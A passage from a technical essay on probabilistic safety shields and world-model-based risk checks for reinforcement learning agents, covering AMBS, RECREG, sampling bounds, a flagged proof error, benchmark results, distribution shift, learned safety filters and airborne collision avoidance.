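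Goodall and Belardinelli also train two critics and use the lower of the two values, so that the shield does not intervene too often. This biases the estimate toward understating the risk, which is the wrong direction for a safety check.

### The sampling theorems

Two theorems describe how accurate the share of safe futures is. Both treat the futures as fully simulated, so neither covers errors in the critic. The first applies when the futures come from the true environment, or from a perfect model of it. It follows from Hoeffding's inequality. The estimate is within ε of the true probability, with a chance of at least 1 − δ, if

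m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With 512 futures and ε = 0.09, the probability that the estimate is off by more than ε is at most δ = 2 · exp(−2 · 512 · 0.09²), or about 0.05%.

The second theorem is for a learned model. It reserves half of ε for sampling error and half for model error, and so needs four times as many futures:

m ≥ 2 · ln(2/δ) / ε².

It also requires the model's one-step error α, measured in total variation distance, to be at most ε/n in every state. At the published settings, δ rises to about 25%, and α can be at most 0.09/30 = 0.003.

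The paper's settings list δ as 1% and describe 512 futures as sufficient under a version of the second theorem that counts only overestimates of safety. With 512 futures, that version gives a δ of 12.6%, and reaching 1% would take about 1,140 futures. The first theorem supports the 1% figure, but it assumes a perfect model.

The model's accuracy still matters much more than the number of futures, because Hoeffding's inequality is very loose here. Suppose an action has a real risk of 10%, and the model understates it by 4.5 percentage points, the half of ε reserved for model error. The chance that at most 5 of 512 futures contain a violation is then less than one in ten million.

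### An error in the proof

The proof of the second theorem gives too low a bound on how much a one-step error of α can change the risk over n steps. It gives nα/2, but the coupling argument gives nα. Suppose the real system never fails, but the model fails with probability α at every step and then stays failed. The real risk is 0 and the model's risk is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. With α = 0.003 and n = 30, the difference is 8.6 percentage points, which exceeds the proof's bound of 4.5.

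The mistake is in a step of the proof that averages over time, comparing how much of the 30 steps the two systems spend in each state. In the example, the model spends about 4.5% of its time in the failed state, because many failures happen late. But the requirement is about whether a failure happens at all, and the probability of that by step 30 is 8.6%. If each failure lasted only one step, the model would spend 0.3% of its time in the failed state, and the risk would still be 8.6%.

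The theorem is therefore false as stated. With 512 futures from the model in the example, the estimate would be wrong by more than nine percentage points about 35% of the time, compared with the 25% the theorem allows. The upper bound on α has to be halved to ε/(2n), which is 0.0015 at the published settings.

In that example the model overestimates the risk, which is inconvenient but safe. An underestimate is more worrying. Suppose the real chance of a violation is 0.35% per step, or 10% over 30 steps, and the model's estimate is 0.05% per step, or 1.5% over 30 steps. The model meets the published accuracy condition, but the action would pass the check about 22% of the time.

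Goodall and Belardinelli's 2024 paper on continuous environments instead limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, to ε²/(2n²). By Pinsker's inequality, this keeps the total variation distance within ε/(2n), which is the correct requirement. The proof still contains the faulty averaging step, but its final bound is valid.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), a paper on a newer shield, repeats the mistake by again setting the permitted one-step error at ε/n. This is harmless if a program computes the model's risk exactly, because the whole margin is then available for model error. If the program samples futures, the limit has to be halved as before.

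### Whether anyone can verify the accuracy condition

If engineers built the three-state cooling model from counts, a cautious formula would require about 19 million visits to a state to reach this accuracy there with 95% confidence. Goodall and Belardinelli, who give the formula, suggest that the model may need this accuracy only in the states that matter for safety.

A neural world model has no table of counts, but another theorem in the 2023 paper connects its latent states to the real ones. If the latent state retains everything in the agent's history that helps identify the real state, the one-step error over real states is no larger than the error over latent states. DreamerV3's training reduces the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution for z and the next-state predictor's, which limits this latent error. The theorem gives good reason to expect training to improve the estimates,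 but it doesn't show that the error ever becomes small enough.

Engineers can't read the error off the training records either, because randomness in the environment keeps the recorded divergence above zero even for a perfect predictor, as with the error estimates of Delgrange and colleagues. For a fair coin toss, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. The 2024 theorem requires a divergence below 0.0000045 at the published settings. DreamerV3 also uses a technique called free bits, which stops training from reducing the divergence once it falls below a set level, normally 1.

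Goodall and Belardinelli report no measurement of α for DreamerV3 in any of the three papers. Their theorems therefore give guarantees for a sufficiently accurate world model, but don't show that the trained models are accurate enough.

### Violations in Atari games

The first experiments compared agents with and without AMBS on five Atari games. Each agent trained for 10 million interactions, with only one run per game. A violation meant something different in each game. It was a crash in Enduro, a loss of energy or a life in KungFuMaster, and a breach of the rules in DoubleDunk, a basketball game.

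| Game | Violations, no shield | Violations, AMBS | Reduction | Best score, no shield | Best score, AMBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 33% | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 92% | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 21% | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97% | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 45% | 4,860 | 145,550 |

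The reductions in DoubleDunk and KungFuMaster are too large to be due to chance, but the one in Enduro might be. Rainbow, an older algorithm without a world model or a shield, had 108,000 violations in Enduro, fewer than the shielded agent. Goodall and Belardinelli have no clear explanation for this. They also tested a version of DreamerV3 that is penalized for violations during training. It did not have fewer violations than AMBS in any of the games, and in Enduro and KungFuMaster it had more than the unconstrained agent.

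Shielding did not noticeably lower the best scores, and in three games they rose. In these games, an agent that avoids being hit usually scores more, so safety and reward mostly align.

These results show that the shield prevented violations, but not that its risk estimates were accurate. A shield can be useful even when its estimates are badly wrong, as long as it usually assigns higher risks to more dangerous actions.

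A violation count is weak evidence about the accuracy of the estimates, as the Enduro figures show. The shielded agent averaged about 0.40 violations per 30 steps, although the tolerated risk over 30 steps was 10%. These figures are compatible only if the violations came in clusters of about four or more. That is possible, since a crash can last several steps, but the published totals aren't detailed enough to confirm it. The totals also include violations from early in training, when the world model was still poor, and from steps where the backup policy chose the action.

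### Safety Gym and the conflict between two policies

Safety and reward conflict in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. A small vehicle has to reach a series of goals while avoiding hazards, and the shortest route often crosses a hazard. When Goodall and Belardinelli applied AMBS to these tasks without changes, the results varied widely between episodes. They suspect that the two policies were counteracting each other, with the task policy repeatedly steering through a hazard towards the goal and the backup policy repeatedly braking.

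Their remedy is to include predicted violations in the task policy's training. The simplest version subtracts predicted cost from reward. Two others also reduce the weight of reward that the agent earns by unsafe behaviour. The table compares the simplest version with DreamerV3 under an adaptive penalty and no shield. The figures are averages over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals for the violations:

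| Task | Violations, AMBS | Violations, penalty only | Reward, AMBS | Reward, penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 9,354 ± 3,734 | 24,996 ± 6,627 | 17.3 | 19.2 |
| PointGoal2 | 29,720 ± 3,850 | 52,157 ± 6,151 | 10.6 | 15.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 11,423 ± 1,479 | 28,639 ± 4,644 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

This is better evidence than the Atari table because it comes from repeated runs. AMBS cut violations by roughly half or more, but it earned less reward in every task. The shield may not account for the whole reduction, since the task policies also trained under different penalties. In longer runs of 10 million frames, only the simplest of the three versions became unstable.

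### RECREG and recovery

RECREG still begins each simulated future with the proposed action, but then follows the backup policy instead of the task policy. This estimates the risk that the agent can no longer recover after that one action. RECREG allows more freedom than AMBS, because the agent may approach a hazard as long as the backup policy can still steer it away. But the estimate gives little information about the task policy's own risk, so it can't replace a check of a policy that will run without a shield.

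RECREG also handles requirements that depend on the past. In Seaquest, where the agent controls a submarine, one requirement is to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. A small automaton counts the steps, and the shield treats the automaton's state as part of the environment's state.

RECREG gives each step a risk allowance to prevent small risks from adding up. The whole run stays within the tolerated risk if the allowances add up to no more than that risk, the backup policy is safe enough at the start, and the risk estimates are correct.

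Goodall and Belardinelli first tested the method on small environments with finitely many states. They measured the share of safe episodes among the last 100 of each run, over ten runs. They compared a version that uses a learned model with one that learns the risk directly, without a model. Both versions met the target in all four tasks where it was 95% or 96%, but of the five tasks with a 99% target, each version met it in only one. Some results fell just short, such as 98.6% and 98.5%, and the 98.5% result is within the reported margin of error. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the failures mainly to larger state spaces, where exploring and estimating are harder.

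A small Pac-Man game with a 99% target shows the effect of not knowing the true probabilities:

| Source of the risk figure | Safe episodes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| True model | 99.7% | 0.995 |
| Model learned from counts | 98.4% | 0.063 |
| Risk learned directly | 89.4% | 0.912 |

With the learned model, the agent was fairly safe but earned almost no reward. Without a model, it earned a lot of reward but violated the requirement in more than 10% of episodes, ten times the permitted share. Only with the true model was it both safe and well rewarded. With the true model, RECREG also earned more reward than the shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues in all four tasks used to compare them. That shield requires the agent to choose an allowance for every possible next state, which complicates learning.

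For image-based tasks, RECREG uses DreamerV3. In Seaquest, over five runs, the violation rates per 10,000 steps were:

| Requirement | No shield | AMBS | RECREG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface only with a diver, avoid hits, keep enough oxygen | 5.3 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver | 17.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

RECREG reduced violations of the second requirement by about 86%, but violations of the first by only 16%, which is within the variation between runs. The unshielded agent already followed the first requirement fairly well, because doing so helps it score. AMBS had slightly fewer violations of both requirements than RECREG but earned less reward, with an average score of about 2,400. The best score in the 2023 experiment, 145,550, came from one episode of one run, so it is weak evidence of what shielding usually achieves.

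In Safety Gym, both shields had far fewer violations than the unshielded agent. On PointGoal2, RECREG still had violations on 2.1% of steps, although its threshold was a 1% risk over the next 30 steps. This suggests that the model underestimated the risk or that the backup policy performed worse in the actual environment than in the model, but the evidence is weak because the rate varied so much between runs.

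The formal guarantee does not apply to these experiments. An allowance of 1% at each of the 1,000 steps in a Safety Gym episode adds up to 1,000%. Keeping the risk of the whole episode at 1% would require an allowance of 0.001% per step. Even with a perfect model, 512 futures without a violation show only that the risk is below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. Confirming an allowance of 0.001% in this way would take about 300,000 futures for every action. Checking 512 futures already roughly doubles the training time.

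### Where the estimates go wrong

The accumulated error in a simulation could be much smaller than the nα bound, because many mistakes, such as a wrong background colour, don't affect safety. Measuring it would require comparing simulated and real futures from the same starting points, but the three papers do not report such a comparison.

Rare violations are harder to predict because the model sees few of them. DreamerV3 trains on the most recent million steps, in batches of 1,024. At RECREG's violation rate for the diver requirement, the million steps contain about 250 violations, and only about one batch in four contains any. A better shield leaves fewer violations for the model to learn from. If violations occurred once in ten million steps, the data would usually contain none, and the model would probably predict none, so all 512 imagined futures would appear safe. A model built from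 counts can at least keep a wide probability range for a transition that nobody has seen, but a single neural network doesn't show this uncertainty.

The head that predicts violations has to be extremely accurate, both in avoiding false alarms and in catching real violations. Suppose it raises a false alarm on one safe step in a thousand. Over 30 steps, about 3% of safe futures would contain a false alarm. This is already more than the 1% that AMBS allows, so the shield would reject almost every action. If the head misses a fifth of all violations, the estimated risk will be about a fifth too low, however many futures the program simulates.

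### Policies that exploit the model that checks them

The policy is also trained in the same model that the shield uses to check it. If the model omits a hazard on a short cut, the short cut offers a reward at no apparent risk, so training favours it. The shield then simulates the short cut in the same model and finds no violation. Training selects whatever scores well in the model, so this can happen without any intention to deceive.

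This effect can be strong. Suppose a training program compares 20 policies for the cooling controller, all with a real daily risk of 3%, and the model's estimates contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A policy chosen in advance has a 16% chance of an estimate below 2%. But if the program picks the policy with the lowest estimate, that estimate will average about 1.1% and have a 97% chance of being below 2%. A search over the weights of a neural network considers far more than 20 possibilities, though the errors in their estimates are not independent.

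The three shields differ in how exposed they are to this problem. In the 2023 version of AMBS, the task policy learns only from reward, so it exploits errors about violations only where they also affect the predicted reward. The 2024 version subtracts predicted cost, which directly rewards the policy for finding states where the model underestimates the danger. RECREG may be the most exposed, because its check simulates the backup policy, which is trained only to minimize predicted cost.

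During training, the real environment corrects some of these errors. An agent that takes the short cut will eventually run into the hazard, the violation enters the data, and the next version of the model should predict it. But each correction requires at least one real violation, and the corrections end when the agent stops learning. Suilen and colleagues saw the same effect in much smaller models, where policies trained on point estimates often did worse in reality than in the model. Goodall and Belardinelli don't measure the size of this effect for DreamerV3.

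### Using several models

One common remedy is an ensemble, a group of models trained separately from different random weights. Their predictions should agree where data are plentiful but will often differ where data are scarce. A cautious shield can simulate futures in every model and use the highest risk estimate. If four of five models estimate an action's risk at below 1% and the fifth estimates it at 6%, the shield would use 6% and reject the action if that exceeds its limit.

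An ensemble also makes exploitation harder, because a policy can only exploit errors that all the models share. Engineers could keep some models out of the policy's training and use them only for the check. In the example with 20 policies, a second model with independent errors would give the chosen policy an estimate below 2% only 16% of the time, instead of 97%.

The models' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, though. If all the models are trained on the same records, and those records contain no violations, every model may estimate zero risk. Training them on separate records helps only if some of those records contain the hazard. Disagreement between the models is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence of safety. The spread of their estimates is also not a confidence interval.

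Goodall and Belardinelli cite two other shields, one by Gronauer and colleagues that uses an ensemble and one of their own that uses a Gaussian process, but they do not compare either with RECREG. An ensemble of five DreamerV3 models would need about five times as much computation as a single model for training and for each check.

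## When the training environment does not represent deployment

Five world models trained on spring records may agree perfectly about the spring and all be wrong about August. This problem is not limited to neural networks, because whether engineers count transitions, compress observations or sample imagined futures, the resulting guarantee applies to the process that produced the data. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the value of evaluating a system inside a model depends on whether the simulated conditions cover those it will operate in.

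### Four kinds of mismatch

The environment's own behaviour can change. In a hotter summer, a normal room might become warm in 10% of hours instead of 5%. That alone would raise the cooling controller's 24-hour risk from 1.5% to 2.8%. If the heat also doubled the chance that a warm room crosses the limit within the hour, the risk would rise to 5.4%.

The agent may also reach states that are rare in the training data, even though the environment is the same. Suppose the operators ask the controller to save more energy, and it now lets the room stay warm for whole afternoons. If the log contains mostly isolated warm hours, the model has almost no data on a room whose walls have absorbed heat since noon. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model of a simulated car without any data in which the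 car entered a forbidden region. When they used the model to predict what would happen if the car drove into that region, the car in the prediction jumped to a safe position somewhere else. More data from the same environment can fix this mismatch if someone gathers it in the states that the training data lacked.

A variable that was constant during training can start to vary. The cooling pump was new when the log began, but after some years of wear, a warm room might return to normal within the hour only 40% of the time instead of 70%. The 24-hour risk would then be 2.4%, even though the hourly chance of going from warm to over-limit is still 1%. The training data don't show that the pump's condition matters, so nothing in training leads a learned encoder to keep information about it. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that if a safe and an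 unsafe state share one latent state, a safety check on the latent state gives the same answer for both. In its comparison of three designs, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels confused such states least. But safety labels can't train an encoder to represent wear that never occurred in training.

Finally, deployment may change how people and other agents behave, and data gathered beforehand can't include these changes. Suppose the building's staff used to open a vent whenever the room felt warm, but stop once they trust the controller. If this triples the chance that a warm room crosses the limit, the 24-hour risk rises to 4.3%. A second controller that draws on the same chilled water could have a similar effect.

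### Why more training data cannot close the gap

Two hypothetical buildings, A and B, behave identically on days up to 30 degrees. On hotter days, A's chiller keeps working and B's cuts out, so the risk of overheating on such a day is 1.5% in A and 100% in B. All the training data come from days below 30 degrees.

Suppose an engineer has a procedure that computes an upper bound on the hot-day risk from training data, and the bound is correct at least 95% of the time in any building. The hot-day risk in building B is 100%, so the procedure must return 100% there at least 95% of the time. The data from building A have the same distribution as the data from B, so the procedure must also return 100% for A at least 95% of the time, which makes it useless.

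This argument holds for any amount of data, so a thousand years of spring records would not help. But it requires that the training data contain no hot days. If one training day in a hundred were above 30 degrees, the two buildings would produce different data, and we could tell them apart with a long enough log.

Without data from hot days, a useful bound requires ruling out building B. This takes an assumption that links training to deployment, such as a manufacturer's specification that the chiller works up to 40 degrees. Data from below 30 degrees can't confirm that assumption.

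### How shift adds to estimation error

Let α be the largest one-step error of the learned model, measured against the training environment in total variation distance. Let β be the largest one-step distance between the training environment and deployment. By the triangle inequality, the learned model is within α + β of the deployment environment at every step. The coupling argument behind the nα bound then gives

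|deployment risk − learned risk| ≤ 1 − (1 − α − β)ⁿ ≤ n(α + β).

With an estimation error of α = 0.001, a shift of β = 0.01 and a horizon of 24 hours, n(α + β) is about 26 percentage points. Four times as much training data would roughly halve α but lower the total only to about 25 points. Once the shift is larger than the estimation error, more data from the training environment barely reduces the total.

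The bound can also be far too pessimistic. In the hotter summer where a normal room becomes warm twice as often, β is 0.05, so the bound is 24 × 0.05, or 120%. This is useless because a probability can't exceed 100%. The actual increase is only 1.3 percentage points. A room that becomes warm has a remaining risk only about 1.3 points higher than one that stays normal, so moving probability from "normal" to "warm" has a limited effect. Moving the same amount from "normal" straight to "over-limit" would raise the risk far more. Engineers therefore need to know which outcomes become more likely, as well as how far apart the two environments are.

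### Assuming a bounded distance

Engineers often assume that the deployment environment lies within a set distance of the training environment. They then compute the highest risk over all environments within that distance, which is called distributionally robust checking. For a finite model, they can use the same backward recursion as for an interval MDP, with ranges that allow for the shift between training and deployment. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that this calculation also covers models whose transition probabilities are drawn at random in every period.

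Suppose the cooling environment's transition probabilities may shift by 0.005 in each hour, but impossible transitions stay impossible. In the worst case, the shift moves probability from "normal" to "warm" when the room is normal, and from "normal" to "over-limit" when it is warm. The 24-hour risk is then 2.4%. If a normal room may also jump straight over the limit, a shift of the same size raises the risk to 12.7%.

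The distance is hard to choose because the training data don't contain it. A more practical method is to find the largest shift the controller can tolerate. For the cooling controller, with impossible transitions excluded, the worst-case risk reaches 2% at an hourly shift of about 0.0028. The engineers can then ask whether a summer, an old pump or a change in staff behaviour could plausibly cause a larger shift, and in this case each of them clearly could.

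Engineers can also vary a known disturbance and see how quickly the risk rises. In *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, Dong, Zhao and Huang sampled runs of a navigating robot at a given level of sensor noise. They sorted each moment by the robot's distance from the nearest obstacle and counted the transitions to build a small Markov chain. Repeating this at other noise levels shows which environments the robot could probably handle. However, the method covers only the disturbances that engineers thought to vary.

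Other methods apply the distance to whole runs instead of single steps. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) builds on conformal prediction, which doesn't need a model of the environment. In the cooling example, the engineers could record the highest temperature on each of 49 independent days. If tomorrow comes from the same distribution, its highest temperature is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 50 days, so the chance that tomorrow is the hottest is at most 2%. If none of the 49 days crossed the limit, the engineers can use the highest temperature from those days as a bound for tomorrow.

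This 2% is an average over both the possible sets of recorded days and tomorrow's weather, so the daily risk can still be above 2% after a particular set of 49 safe days.

To allow for a total variation distance of ε between training and deployment, the engineers have to calibrate for a risk of 2% − ε instead. The number of days they need rises quickly:

| Permitted shift ε | Fewest recorded days for a 2% risk |
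|---|---|
| 0 | 49 |
| 0.5 percentage points | 66 |
| 1 percentage point | 99 |
| 1.5 percentage points | 199 |
| 1.9 percentage points | 999 |
| 2 percentage points | impossible |

If the chosen ε is too small, the guarantee weakens gradually. If ε is one percentage point and the real shift is three, the risk bound rises from 2% to 4%. But a hot summer could easily shift the distribution by far more. Zhao and colleagues' formal set-up also excludes any event that had zero probability in training, so it would not cover a new kind of failure.

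A small shift at each step can become a large one over a whole run. In one example from the same paper, the noise in an aircraft's height has a standard deviation of 3 feet in training and 3.5 feet in deployment. The total variation distance between the two noise distributions is about 0.07 at any one moment, but over 100 moments with independent noise, the distance between the distributions of full histories is at least 0.44. Zhao and colleagues use the fact that the distribution of a single number computed from the history, such as the lowest height, can't shift by more than the distribution of histories does. It often shifts by much less, so bounding that shift directly is better.

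Total variation distance also describes a hotter summer poorly, because it ignores how much hotter the days are. If every summer day is warmer than every spring day, the total variation distance between the two sets of temperatures is 1, whether the gap is one degree or twenty. The Wasserstein distance measures the gap in degrees.

To turn that into a risk, imagine pairing spring days with summer days so that the average difference in peak room temperature, μ, is as small as possible. By Markov's inequality, the share of pairs that differ by more than R degrees is at most μ/R. If L is the temperature limit, then

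P(summer peak above L) ≤ P(spring peak above L − R) + μ/R.

The engineers thus need a safety margin of R degrees in spring, and the bound increases by μ/R. With a margin of one degree, even an average difference of 0.01 degrees adds one percentage point to the bound. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) has a term of this kind in its theorem. The extra term disappears if the engineers can show that the difference is less than the margin every day, not just on average.

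Published methods often use Wasserstein distance to account for sampling error, which is a different problem from a shift between training and deployment. In *Data-Driven Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Nonlinear Disturbances* (2024), the permitted distance shrinks as the number of samples grows. This is correct when the environment is unknown but does not change. *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for Switched Stochastic Systems with Distributional Uncertainty* (2022) allows the distance to represent either sampling error or shift. If the distance represents the shift from spring to summer, engineers should not reduce it just because they have collected more spring data.

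### Assuming that deployment belongs to the same family

A company that installs cooling controllers in many buildings can assume that all the buildings, old and new, are random draws from the same population, even if a new building doesn't resemble any particular old one. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) derive a guarantee from this assumption in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*. Their environments share states and actions but differ in parameters such as wind strength. The guarantee doesn't require knowing the parameters or their distribution.

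One method divides a sample of environments into two groups and uses the first to produce a policy. In each environment of the second group, it runs the policy many times, builds an interval MDP from the transition counts, and computes the policy's worst-case performance in that MDP. The lowest of these results becomes the performance guarantee. This leaves open how often a new environment would give a lower result.

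Suppose the agent's performance in each sampled environment were known exactly. If more than a share ε of all environments fell below some performance level, the chance that N randomly sampled environments all met that level would be less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. With N = 300 and 99% confidence, this gives ε = 1.5%. Schnitzer and colleagues obtain a higher bound of 2.7% because they allow for a few of the 300 learned models being wrong.

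One test used a drone that had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle in varying weather. The guarantee was a success probability of at least 71%, with at most a 2.7% chance that a new environment would give a lower one. When the policy was tested in 1,000 new environments, its success probability fell below 71% in 0.3% of them. The user can get a higher performance guarantee by ignoring the worst few environments, but this also raises the chance that performance in a new environment will fall below the guarantee. Ignoring the worst ten raised the bound on that chance to 7.5%, and the measured share of new environments in which the drone fell below the guarantee to 5.7%.

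For the cooling company, a similar result might guarantee a daily risk of at most 2% in all but 2.7% of buildings. A randomly chosen new building would then have a daily risk of at most 4.7%, because the guarantee does not limit the risk in the excluded 2.7%.

This theorem does not require choosing a distance, but it does assume that the new environment is drawn at random. If the company installs its controller only in the hottest tenth of buildings, all the bad cases may be in that tenth, which would raise their share from 2.7% to 27%. If the company expands to a country with a different climate, the theorem gives no bound.

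The guarantee is also harder to obtain for one building over time, because each summer counts as one environment and a bound of 2.7% would take well over a hundred summers. If the climate is warming, the summers are also not random draws from a fixed population. A simulator can generate enough summers, but then someone has to show that it produces the right mixture of them.

### Assuming known physical structure

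Knowledge of physics can help engineers predict what will happen in conditions the data does not cover. Suppose a room receives 5 kilowatts of heat from its equipment, plus 1 kilowatt for each degree that it is hotter outside than inside. The chiller can remove 15 kilowatts, and the room should stay at 24 degrees. Engineers can estimate the 1-kilowatt figure from mild days and calculate that the chiller will be unable to keep the room at 24 degrees when it is more than 34 degrees outside, even though the log contains no day that hot.

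This achieves much more than counting could, but only if the formula holds in hot weather. Many chillers lose capacity as the air outside gets hotter. If this one can remove only 12 kilowatts on a hot day, it cannot keep up at 31 degrees. To set a range for the capacity, the engineers could use the manufacturer's test data or heat a test room. A range based only on mild days would again depend on the formula holding in hot weather.

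Knowing the model's structure also reduces the amount of data needed. Schnitzer and colleagues combine the counts for two transitions when both depend on the parameters in exactly the same way, which narrows both ranges. Combining transitions that actually differ narrows the range around the wrong value.

*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) uses known physics to protect a four-legged robot that navigates between obstacles. Before each movement, a filter calculates what would happen if the robot started to brake. It checks the distance to obstacles in 120 directions at 20 future moments and corrects the movement if the robot could not stop in time. The rules of braking are the same on every map, so the filter doesn't have to relearn them on a new one.

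The robot reached 90% success in training and 61.4% in simulated environments with a large shift. On two real maps, its success rates were 73.3% and 76.7%. In the simulated tests, it outperformed earlier methods by up to 61 percentage points. These rates are still far from what most people would call safe. They don't contradict the theorem, which applies to a simplified model that moves continuously across a plane and covers only the future moments that the filter checks. Real sensor readings arrive at intervals, and a real robot doesn't follow every command exactly.

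### Learned safety filters under changed conditions

Several robotics groups have tested safety checks derived entirely from a learned world model. A latent safety filter scores each latent state by how close the robot will come to failure even if it does its best to avoid failing. When the score for a proposed action is too low, a fallback policy takes over. The score is a safety margin, not a probability, so these experiments can't show whether an estimated 2% chance of violation is correct, but they do show how a learned check behaves when its model is wrong.

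Seo and colleagues addressed states that are rare in the training data. They trained an ensemble to predict the next latent state and treated strong disagreement within it as a failure to avoid. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. They trained the world model on 3,000 runs and tested the filters from 1,000 random starting positions:

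| Filter | Failed | Neither failed nor finished |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% |
| Learned score only | 30% | 1% |
| Learned score and ensemble disagreement | 20% | 8% |

Adding ensemble disagreement to the learned score cut the failures by a third, but one attempt in five still failed and more attempts went unfinished. The statistical guarantee on the disagreement threshold limits how often the filter raises false alarms in familiar conditions, but not how often it misses an unfamiliar danger.

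Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, changed the dynamics instead. Their simulated car drove at a constant speed in training. In the tests, random disturbances changed its speed, its steering or both at every step, so that it sometimes stood still and sometimes moved at nearly twice its usual speed. They compared a fixed safety threshold with one that becomes stricter when the learned scores turn out to have been too optimistic. The table gives the average number of steps per run, out of roughly 600, on which the safety score was too low:

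| Conditions | No filter | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Disturbed speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Disturbed steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

With the fixed threshold, the disturbances roughly tripled or quadrupled the number of low-score steps. The adaptive threshold did better in every condition. However, Huriot and colleagues counted low scores, not collisions, and the scores came from the same learned function that the filter used. If that function is inaccurate for a faster car, the counts in the table may be inaccurate too.

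In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The car hit an obstacle under both of the earlier methods. The ensemble members' predictions still agreed inside the slippery area because all the members had learned the same normal speed. The adaptive threshold didn't adjust in time because it compares the learned score with an updated score from the same model, and for several steps the two scores were consistent but wrong.

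Cao and Bansal's own filter compares the predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next camera image. When the two differ, the filter uses the worst score among a range of latent states around its next prediction. It detected that the car was moving too far at each step and steered it away in time.

Cao and Bansal also tested the filters on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They trained the world model on 350 successful and 150 failed throws. They then replayed 20 successful and 20 failed throws with each of four filters under each of three conditions, for 480 runs in all. When the conditions matched training, every filter prevented many of the failures. When the arm jerked the tomato out suddenly, the ensemble method and Cao and Bansal's method still prevented many, but the other two mostly did not. When the camera images were delayed by ten steps,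 or about two-thirds of a second, Cao and Bansal's method prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other three.

These results are useful, but the theorem behind the filter is weak at the settings used on the robot. It limits how often the prediction error exceeds the range that the filter considers. The limit is 45% of steps, plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer, and it need only hold for 75% of runs. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal state that the method gives no formal safety guarantee.

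Changing the robot also reduces the benefit of a learned filter. *CrossSafe* (2026) trained one filter on four types of robot and tested it on a fifth. Without a filter, 64.1% of attempts ended in a collision. The filter cut this to 39.8% on the familiar robots and 49.8% on the unfamiliar one, so the reduction was about three-fifths as large on the unfamiliar robot.

### Airborne collision avoidance

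Aviation has dealt with the same problem in a system already in use. Large passenger aircraft carry equipment called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision threatens. Engineers wrote its rules by hand over many years. For its successor, ACAS X, engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory modeled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, assigned penalties to collisions and unnecessary alerts, and worked backward to find the best advice in each state. The onboard equipment looks up the results in a table.

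This calculation uses a simple model in which the other aircraft's vertical speed changes at random from one second to the next, and the pilots follow the advice after a random delay. The model is simple because a more realistic one would have too many states. The advice is therefore optimal only for a simplified airspace, and the engineers need other evidence of how it would perform in the real one.

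For this they use a separate, more detailed encounter model, fitted to recorded radar tracks. It describes how altitude, speed, turning and climbing vary together, and how they change during an encounter. A computer draws many encounters from this model and simulates each with and without the collision avoidance system. The usual measure is how often two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The risk ratio is the probability of this event with the system divided by the probability without it, so a ratio of 0.1 means that the system prevents nine-tenths of these events.

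Evaluating the optimised advice on a separate model makes it harder for the advice to benefit from errors in the model used to optimise it. But if the encounter model is wrong about the airspace, the risk ratio will be wrong too. The older encounter models used to certify TCAS had this problem. The Lincoln engineers compared them with recorded tracks and found that they missed important features of real encounters. The older models also didn't represent the current mix of aircraft, newer flight procedures or aircraft without transponders.

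The laboratory built new models from radar data covering much of the United States. It separated encounters in which air traffic controllers are likely to intervene from those in which the aircraft fly independently, because a controller's instructions make the two flight paths depend on each other. It also modeled unusual aircraft such as gliders and balloons, and in 2018 it published an updated model of encounters under air traffic control. Engineers also ran ACAS X on recorded encounters in which TCAS had issued advice, and adjusted the penalties when ACAS X gave alerts that pilots or controllers would find disruptive.

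A radar may detect an aircraft only once every five to twelve seconds, and many transponders report altitude in steps of 100 feet, so the engineers have to reconstruct the movements in between. Collisions are too rare to appear in radar data in useful numbers, so the model produces dangerous encounters by combining features of ordinary ones. These encounters are realistic only if the features combine in the same way when aircraft are very close.

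Pilots can also respond differently from how the model predicts. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. TCAS had told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. A later version of TCAS is better at reversing its advice when one aircraft doesn't comply, and safety studies now include pilots who respond late or not at all.

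The encounter models assume that future traffic will come from the same population as the recorded traffic. Small drones break this assumption because they fly at heights and in patterns that are rare in the older radar data. Estimating their collision risk requires new encounter models, and the first versions must rely partly on assumptions about how people will use the drones.

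## Testing the estimate against real trials and monitoring it in use

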